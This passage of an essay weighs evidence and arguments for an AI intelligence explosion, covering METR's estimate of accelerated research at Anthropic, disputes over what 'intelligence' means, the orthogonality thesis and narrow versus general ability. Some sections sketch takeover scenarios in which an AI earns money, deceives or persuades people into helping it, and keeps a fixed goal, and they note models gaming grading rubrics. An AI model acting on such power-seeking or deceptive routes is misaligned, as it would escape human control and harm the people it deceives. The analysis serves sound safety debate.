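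The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. AI often writes more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in code is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines, and research output rises by a factor of 2.1. If half of the remaining code is code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand, and it contributes nothing, the factor falls to about 1.5.

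Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI coding tools do not supply. If researchers' work accounts for a little over half of software progress and compute accounts for the rest, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and making them 1.5 times as productive would speed it up by a factor of about 1.25. An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to nearly a doubling of the pace. These figures leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding, so the true effect could be larger.

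### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra makes the same kind of calculation in reverse. She starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast, and asks how much help AI would have to give researchers to produce that speedup.

AI models improve because developers use more compute to train them and because better software lets developers get more out of that compute. If progress speeds up while compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for the whole increase. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit of progress each per year. For the total to rise from two units a year to four, software would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

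Cotra next accounts for the compute that researchers need for their experiments. If this compute and the researchers' work matter equally, the work required grows with the square of the speedup in software progress, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the work. Since faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten times the work. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

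This is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, which Cotra finds surprising given how uncertain her own figure is. The agreement is not strong support, since METR had good reasons to distrust the polls and Cotra's figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. For example, Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounted for two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If compute is that important to progress, the increase in progress has to be cubed instead of squared, so two to three times the progress would take 8 to 27 times the work.

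Cotra's figure is also much higher than the 1.5 to 2.8 estimated from code data. Timing could explain some of the gap, because the code figures are from the spring and METR's assessment ran until late October, by which time Anthropic had better models. AI may also help a great deal with work other than coding. Or the acceleration may be smaller than METR's main estimate. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, Cotra's method requires software to improve 1.8 times as fast, which would take only about 3.2 times as much research work, before any allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find. That is not far above the estimates from code. AI almost certainly helps AI researchers now, but nobody has shown convincingly whether it makes them twice or ten times as productive.

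### Sceptical readings of the evidence

In November 2025, the information-systems scholar Mohamed El Louadi examined the progress of AI models and found no sign of self-improvement. His figures could not have shown much even if it had been happening, because he calculated the curve he called "observed" from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Such a curve follows the formula whether or not AI is improving itself.

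El Louadi also pointed out that models were gaining less each year on a well-known test, but their scores were already close to the maximum. Suppose models score 70% one year, 85% the next and 92.5% the year after. Their gains shrink from 15 points to 7.5, even though they halve their errors each year. Any test with a maximum score has to show shrinking gains eventually, however fast models improve. AECI, the Anthropic index that METR used, is less prone to this problem because it combines many tests of different difficulty. El Louadi also wrote only a month after the acceleration began, so he could hardly have seen it. He was right that the available evidence did not establish self-improvement, but his data were not evidence against it.

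Other signs can overstate acceleration. Investors often cite revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies apart from Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company was accelerating. For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

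A pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong has questioned how METR presented its data on Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the writer redraws METR's graph in several ways and suggests that progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, the first of a new family of models above its Opus line, and then continued 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump may not happen again, so it would be a mistake to treat it as part of a lasting trend. But this reading still includes a lasting acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's, and the writer agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone.

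METR's estimate was higher than several informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the estimate upward, but the data are still uncertain.

The technologist Ramez Naam raised a more important doubt in September 2026. He accepted that AI helps with AI research, but estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, when 15% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. This is much closer to the threshold than Naam's estimate.

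Much of the difference between such estimates can come from how much they assume AI helps. The 9% figure relies on the Anthropic engineers' estimate that AI had made them four times as productive. If it had made them only 1.5 times as productive, the gain would be about 2.6% per point, and the loop would have to be nearly six times stronger. The 2025 trial is a reason not to take the engineers' own figure at face value. METR's assessment, published after both estimates, makes a small effect less likely, because so little help could hardly have caused most of a doubling. That counts against Naam's estimate, but the strength of the loop also depends on how much further progress the extra research brings, which METR did not measure separately.

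### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links and considers what METR's assessment adds to the evidence for each. Better models have to provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more effective research even if compute stays the same, and more effective research has to produce better models. If any link is too weak, the loop will not sustain itself.

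Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about the effect of better models on research labour. Models improved by about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate, but the research labour they supplied seems to have grown much more than he would have expected from that improvement. He now thinks this effect is much stronger than he previously believed, assuming METR is right about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

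The findings are weaker evidence about whether labour can make up for a lack of compute. Progress sped up although training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra researchers barely help without extra compute. But training compute was still growing, and METR's assessment does not show what would happen if it stopped, as an explosion through software alone assumes. Davidson also takes seriously a more moderate view, that a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration only once progress was several times as fast as today. An acceleration of 1.9 times is too small to test that view. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

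There is a little more evidence about the link from research to better models. If factors other than AI caused some of the acceleration in late 2025, developers may have found progress easier than before, which would make this link somewhat stronger. That would partly offset the weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it another way, such as by faster hiring, more compute for experiments, or a richer supply of good ideas. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way".

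Cotra is more worried, because she thinks the acceleration could compound. Ideas get harder to find, and the human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to give researchers more and more help to keep progress at twice the old speed. If it does, part of the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion would require already exists. She writes that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a simple extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds.

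METR's data do not yet show such compounding. METR fitted one steady rate of progress to the period before October 2025 and another to the period after it, and estimated that the second was 1.9 times the first. Three years at the faster rate would produce as much progress as 5.7 years at the old one. If progress were instead two, four and then eight times as fast in successive years, the total would be 14 years' worth. These two paths are almost the same in the first year, and only about a year of data exists. The harder ideas that Cotra expects might also take more than a year to slow progress noticeably, so a year of faster progress does not prove that AI's help has been growing fast enough to sustain that speed.

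Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would have to show that research keeps accelerating after developers stop adding staff and compute, or at least include a measurement showing that better models speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. No published study has done either.

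## What "intelligence" has to mean in the argument

If AI research began to accelerate by itself, that would show only that AI was getting better at AI research. Defenders of the singularity argument infer that machines will outdo people at everything and could overpower them, largely by calling both kinds of ability "intelligence". They use the word for at least five things: a quantity that can double, skill at designing AI, the ability to solve almost any kind of problem, efficiency in reaching whatever goals one has, and power over the world.

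An argument *equivocates* if a word changes meaning between premises, so that they seem to support a conclusion that does not follow from them. The table shows which meaning of "intelligence" each step of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument requires.

| Step | What "intelligence" has to mean |
|---|---|
| AI takes over the work of improving AI | Skill at designing AI |
| Improvements feed on one another until AI is superintelligent | A quantity that can grow many times over, and ability at almost every intellectual task |
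| The leading system becomes unstoppable | Power over the world |
| A superintelligence could have almost any goal | Efficiency in reaching given goals |
| Almost any goal gives it reason to seek power | Efficiency in reaching goals, and enough general understanding to see that power would help |

The argument can use "intelligence" in several senses if its defenders can show that the abilities go together. Good connects two of them by definition, since he counts designing machines among the intellectual activities at which an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people. But this definition makes it harder to show that anyone will build such a machine, because one that excelled at everything except designing AI would not qualify.

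### Turing and his cleverer contemporaries

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, whose small lead in design ability supposedly made an enormous difference. Thorstad accuses Chalmers of equivocating, because the example is about design ability and the thesis is about intelligence. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design what he designed. If greater intelligence always brought greater design ability, they should have been better than Turing at designing it.

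Chalmers could avoid this objection by speaking only of design ability. Thorstad replies that the example would then fail for other reasons. Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything, in which case design ability vanished in the next generation instead of growing. Turing's achievements also suggest he was a far better designer than the average person, not just slightly better.

The point about Turing's machines matters less now than it would have a few years ago, because a defender could instead cite Claude, which writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. The point about Turing himself is harder to answer. We judge designers' ability mainly by what they design, so without an independent measure of that ability, nobody can show that a small difference in it caused a large difference in results.

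Chalmers lists a gap between intelligence and design ability among the ways the proportionality thesis could fail. The story of Turing does not rule out such a gap.

### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a different equivocation. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means *general intelligence*, the kind people have but more of it. In the second, it means *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal.

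Müller and Cannon then test whether either meaning would work in both premises. They think the orthogonality thesis is no longer credible if both premises are about general intelligence, because people can think about their goals, decide that some are bad, and change them. Even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to question that goal. A machine better than people at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

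If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon accept that the machine could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play board games better than any human, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. In the usual story, such a program becomes a threat when it works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. To reach either conclusion, it must reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can reconsider its problem as the general does, they see no reason why it would stop before asking whether some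 things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. Müller and Cannon's example of a general who gives up a battle fits this view, since the general is still trying to win the war.

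Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would use its existing goal to judge whether another was better. If a machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would nearly always keep the one it had. Häggström gives a strange exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changes its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

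He treats moral thoughts similarly. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether it would be bad to kill everyone. If by "bad" it meant "leading to fewer wins at Go", it would conclude that killing everyone was not bad, as long as this did not reduce its wins. If it meant "against the Ten Commandments", it would conclude that killing everyone was bad but would have no reason to care.

This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, because "intelligence" can mean "skill at reaching goals in a wide range of situations" in both premises, and a machine has a reason to think broadly about how to reach its final goal without giving up that goal. However, Häggström assumes that the machine has a stable final goal by which it judges everything else. He admits that his defence of this assumption is partly circular, and that people may not have final goals at all. An AI system with several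 conflicting aims might revise them much as people do.

Even then, it might not arrive at aims that were good for us. Häggström says reflection would make every superintelligence moral only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. The moral truth might also not favour human survival. If only pleasure mattered, for instance, a superintelligence might replace people with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

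Häggström, crediting a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, describes a middle possibility in which systems that reflect on their goals settle on one of a limited number of end points, some much better for people than others. Developers would then have to make sure that a system started close to a good one. Nobody knows which of these possibilities is right, so Müller and Cannon's objection gives reason to be less confident of catastrophe but does not refute the argument.

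### Measuring intelligence

The claim that intelligence will double requires a scale to measure it on. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Jesse Prinz is among those who doubt that the concept of general intelligence makes sense. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom The New Atlantis quotes with approval, concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

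Kelly's conclusion is too strong. Häggström agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, but he counts it as increasing if it rises on at least one and falls on none. By this standard, a machine that was better than people at everything would be more intelligent than they are, even without a single scale. But nobody could say that it was twice as intelligent, or rank a system that was better at mathematics against one that was better at persuasion. Kelly's objection therefore weakens claims about how fast intelligence will grow more than it weakens the definition of superintelligence.

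*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises ranking all minds on a single scale, and notes that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on such a ranking. If AI is a strange kind of intelligence, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us. Neither such failures nor a brilliant result on one kind of test would settle whether a system has great general ability.

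The same progress can look explosive on one scale of intelligence and modest on another, so having a scale would not settle the matter. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Hutter illustrates this with a world that contains only chess, where a perfect player has an intelligence of 1 and programs improve steadily until they reach that score. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the programs' scores rise to infinity, as in Walsh's example of a mathematical singularity, even though the programs play exactly as they did before.

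Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they score every agent between 0 and 1. Having a maximum score seems to rule out an explosion, but a small gain on the scale could still have a huge effect on the world. Hutter points out that when agents compete, a tiny advantage near the top might decide which of them survives, just as a fraction of a second decides a race. He thinks people are probably far below the maximum, though he can't exclude that we are already close.

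In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from those it has already seen. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles he uses to test intelligence may measure only a talent for that kind of puzzle.

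On Chollet's definition, an AI system could become superhuman at designing AI without becoming more intelligent, by practising a lot. It might still be dangerous, but a system that needed ten million attempts to learn each skill would have trouble with tasks that nobody can practise that often, such as taking over a country. His definition is therefore more useful for judging whether a system could cope with new situations than how well it does AI research.

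### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which only computing power increases rapidly, from a rapid increase in intelligence itself, though writers often combine the two. The difference in intelligence between people and dogs, for example, is not only a difference in speed.

If someone ran AI systems and the simulated world they live in a thousand times as fast, the systems would behave exactly as before and notice no difference. If only the systems sped up, they could think longer about each thing they observe, and should make better decisions. But from their perspective, they would also wait longer for new information, and there may be a limit to how much thinking can get out of the information they have. This limit is easy to reach in some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, where a perfect player cannot improve by thinking faster.

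Chalmers replies that speed can produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us, even if a human genius could have had each of its thoughts. The example is persuasive about thinking, but the Manhattan Project also needed enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone would not have built them.

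For the risk argument, the distinction matters most where progress depends on the outside world. Speed alone could greatly accelerate mathematics and much of programming, but it would do less for work that has to wait for experiments, construction or people's decisions.

### From intelligence to power

Müller and Cannon's version of the argument uses a single premise to get from superintelligence to loss of control, on the grounds that it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself. Philosophical Disquisitions' *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) takes the better approach of treating the connection between intelligence and power as a separate question.

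However intelligent a machine was, it would have almost no power if it ran on a single computer with no connection to anything else and had no money, laboratory or allies. Nobody would read the theorems it proved, and it could think of a thousand promising drugs but not find out which of them worked.

Now suppose the AI can send messages. It could then use its intelligence to earn money working for people online, pay a laboratory to run its experiments, and persuade or deceive people into helping it. If it began with $1,000 and doubled its money every month, it would have about a billion dollars after 20 months. But it could keep doubling its money only if it found enough customers or investments and nobody stopped it. Hutter notes that more intelligent people tend to have more power and economic success, but the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful.

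Chollet has made a similar point about people. In a summary of his essay against the intelligence explosion, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that our environment, rather than our brains, currently limits our intelligence, and that much of our intelligence is stored in our civilisation. Chollet also complained that believers in the explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human.

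The comparison with chimpanzees supports both of them. Humans have enormous power over chimpanzees, in large part because of differences between their brains. But a single person left in a forest without tools or companions would not rule the chimpanzees there, and might not survive. People became powerful by working together and by inheriting knowledge and tools from earlier generations. AI systems also inherit much of that knowledge through training on human writing, and they could work together in large numbers.

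Developers also don't isolate their systems like the machine in the example. They connect them to the internet and give them tools, computing power and paying customers. The isolated machine shows that intelligence is not the same as power, but it doesn't show that a real superintelligence would be powerless. How much power it could gain would depend partly on what people gave it and how soon they noticed that something was wrong. Chalmers notes that it can be unclear whether someone without the necessary resources lacks an ability or just can't use it, and says that this hardly matters for his purposes. The distinction does matter for existential risk, because people may be able to withhold the resources.

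### Stating the argument without the word

Some defenders of the argument think critics make too much of the word "intelligence". Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that most ordinary concepts do. Chalmers makes a more useful reply by restating the argument without the word.

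Chalmers replaces intelligence with two abilities, which he calls G and H. G has to be *self-amplifying*, meaning that people can build systems with more G than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more of it. H is an ability we care about, such as the ability to do science or take over the world, and it has to increase as G does. If these conditions hold and nothing intervenes, G will explode, and so will H. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some particular kind of reasoning. Someone who doesn't believe in general intelligence can still agree that some systems program better than others.

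To defend this version, one has to show that G is self-amplifying, not just that it can be used to improve itself. Chalmers recalls a teacher at one of his talks who suggested a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including training teachers, so superteachers would train even better ones and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts this, because a teacher who is 10% better may not train teachers who are 10% better, and the human brain limits how much anyone can learn. AI research may be different, since engineers can redesign the system that does the learning. But it is self-amplifying if and only if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and the available estimates of r include values above and below 1.

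Defenders must also show that H rises quickly enough with G. Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H, a very weak condition. Suppose each generation of AI has 10% more G than the one before. If H grows in proportion to G, it increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If instead H starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time G doubles, a hundredfold increase takes 99 doublings, or 720 generations. Both cases meet Chalmers's condition, but only the first looks much like an explosion in H.

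Chalmers says it is an open question how closely such abilities are connected, and warns that connections found in people may not hold in machines. He adds that a system with a high level of G does not need H, as long as it can build another system that has it. An AI excellent at research but bad at politics could perhaps build one that was good at politics. But the new system would have to learn what works in politics, and if records of past politics were not enough, it would have to try things out on people, which takes time.

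The ability to build better systems also does not guarantee that anyone will build them. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is motivation. People might decide not to build more capable AI, or the AI systems might decide not to build their successors.

How much the restated argument proves depends on H. If H is skill at mathematical reasoning, the argument could be sound and have nothing to do with extinction. For the argument to support existential risk, H has to be an AI's ability to take power from people who are trying to keep it, using resources the AI could obtain. Evidence that AI is getting better at AI research supports only the part of the argument about G. To support the rest, researchers would have to show that as systems improve at AI research, they also improve at persuasion, strategy and acting in unfamiliar situations, or can build systems that do.

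## Whether success on narrow tasks leads to general ability

People who expect an intelligence explosion often present success at chess, coding or mathematics as a step towards general AI. Critics reply that nobody has shown how success on these narrow tasks would lead to general ability. The argument for existential risk depends on that link, because skill at designing AI is not enough to take over the world.

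### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, discussed the *first-step fallacy* in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). This is the assumption that all AI programs lie on a single line leading to human-level intelligence, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

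The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the same assumption in more recent announcements. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she noted that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards much more general AI. She thought the obstacle had always been the lack of common sense, the unstated knowledge people rely on in everyday situations.

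The complaint that success on narrow tasks does not lead to general ability applies to Deep Blue. Its engineers built it to search through chess positions, and improving that search would not have enabled it to summarise a letter. The complaint is weaker for large language models, because developers train them to predict text on almost every subject people write about. They then train the same network on many different tasks, so an improvement made for one task can show up in others. GPT-3 turned out to be a step towards systems that can do far more than it could.

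An AI system can learn many tasks without its skills transferring between them, if its developers train it on each one. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by the LessWrong contributor invertedpassion (2026), describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that sells training tasks to AI companies. To teach a model to handle cross-border acquisitions, for example, a data company hires an expert in such deals to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. A model trained on thousands of these tasks would be able to do more kinds of work even if learning one did not help it with the others.

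### Broad but uneven

Today's models are too broad to count as narrow AI, but they fail at too many ordinary tasks to count as general. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence. He points out that it can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos, though he adds that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3. If AI keeps developing this way, there may be no moment when it becomes general, so it is more useful to ask how far improvements in one area carry over to others.

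Progress has been fastest in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that in October 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that it also had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results show that models can make important discoveries, but mathematics is a field where it is unusually clear what counts as success.

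ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of general ability because it puts a system into small interactive games without telling it the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. This rise is hard to explain unless models have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. But developers had eight months to train their models on similar games, so these scores are weaker evidence of general ability than the same scores would have been in March.

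*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on more practical work. It gave them real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Judging a freelance project usually takes a person, so the rise is evidence against the idea that AI improves only at work that a program can check. It doesn't show whether the models gained this ability from training on mathematics and coding or from training on similar projects.

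Models can also score well on a test without being reliable. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

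Small error rates matter in long projects. If a job has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will complete all 50 without a mistake only about 22% of the time. Agents can correct some of their mistakes, but only if they can tell that something has gone wrong.

AI models perform less impressively on tests of real work than on most benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

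*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. Naam used models' test scores to estimate the length of task they should be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. For a model with an estimate of 40 hours, OpenAI's figure would be a little over an hour.

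Some of this gap may come from the way Naam converted test scores into task lengths. Real work is also messier than most tests, and METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models did much worse on less structured tasks. Naam found that the gap was growing, since OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the test scores implied. If he is right, only part of the improvement on tests is carrying over to real work. A constant gap would not count against transfer, because the length of the real tasks models can complete would be growing as fast as the length of the test tasks.

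### Training on answers that a program can check

Some of this unevenness comes from a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Developers have a model make many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. They then adjust the model to make it more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct answers. Suppose 5 out of 100 attempts succeed. Training on those five might raise the success rate to 10%, which gives the next round twice as many successes to learn from. If all 100 attempts fail, the model has no successes to learn from.

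The method works best when checking is quick and reliable. A program can test code in seconds, but it can't test whether a new line of research will still look worthwhile in two years. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, another task without an automatic check, the models did worse than people.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion overlook the difference between success on narrow tasks and general ability. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he accepts that the gains in coding and mathematics are real. He argues that they are what one would expect from training on checkable answers, and do not show that models are improving in the other ways that self-improvement would require. He makes the same point about METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled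 in speed, because that finding also rests on tests with checkable answers.

Salvaggio is right that success on narrow tasks does not imply general ability, but he doesn't show that gains are limited to tasks with checkable answers. Patel points out that developers first built reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, to solve high-school mathematics and simple coding problems. People now use them for many other kinds of work. The gains seem to spread to other tasks, though unevenly.

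Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. He thinks a group of AI agents would converge on the same ideas because they are all copies of one model. The comparison fits better for a model that judges its own work than for one learning mathematics, because a proof checker rejects a false proof no matter how many copies of the model accept it. An experiment can also give a result that none of the copies predicted.

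*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that Salvaggio cites, argues that every self-improvement loop replaces human judgement with some signal, and that the quality of that signal limits how far the system can improve. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so human skill doesn't limit the loop. In research, the signal might be another model's rating of a paper, and the loop would tend to produce papers that model rates highly.

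Developers are trying to extend the method to work that no program can check. They write *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a model can use to grade an answer, and the survey describes systems that improve their own rubrics. If this succeeds, more kinds of work will become checkable, and Salvaggio's objection will apply to fewer tasks. If it fails, models may learn to meet the criteria without doing the work well.

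### Patel's route through AI research

Like Chalmers, Patel argues that AI does not need to be general itself if it is good enough at AI research to build more general systems. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more cautious. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), he gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

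Patel uses mathematics to predict what will happen to AI research. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." Patel accepts this, but replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

He thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof may be worth little to them unless it leads to new ideas. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, even if no one knows why the methods work. Working through a long list of well-defined problems is therefore much more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

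Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because many researchers already knew about *attention*, its central technique. Patel expects AI to find such combinations by being persistent and knowing many fields.

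The example is easier to accept with hindsight, because we now know which ideas to combine. If a researcher in 2015 had known of 50 promising techniques, there would have been 19,600 ways to combine three of them. An AI system could try them all only if small, cheap experiments showed which combinations would work in large models, and researchers disagree about how often such experiments can show this. Still, this kind of search would suit AI much better than people.

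Patel's argument that better AI research will lead to general ability relies on the fact that learning methods often work well outside the field they came from. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems to be general in the way that people are.

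The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hardest part. Someone has to turn a vague aim such as general intelligence into a measure that AI can improve without gaming it, and build the data and tasks to go with it. Patel suggested several measures in reply:

- how well a model predicts text it has never seen
- how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen
- how quickly it could work out general relativity if it had been trained only on data from before 1700
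- how many open problems in mathematics it can solve

These tests would be hard to pass without real ability, but none of them measures persuasion, political judgement or the management of a long project. Patel answers that intelligence is general, so improvements in it will improve performance in every area, but this is the claim his critics dispute. His historical examples partly support it, but in each one people chose which new uses to pursue and prepared much of the training data. A fully automated process would have to do both.

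Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for doubting that superintelligence is near, take the opposite view in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They expect AI to make rapid progress on checkable goals such as efficiency, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress overall, because the work that AI can't speed up could become a bottleneck. Patel would reply that most AI research is checkable. Nobody has measured how much of it is, and even Kapoor and Narayanan say it remains to be seen whether AI companies need open-ended research to make rapid progress.

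### An experiment with unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can already do the less checkable part. They gave AI agents the main research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

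One question was whether the personality of a language model can be separated into traits that people can control by changing the model's internal parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, computing power for experiments, and internet access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

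The authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had estimated the agents' chance of getting at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

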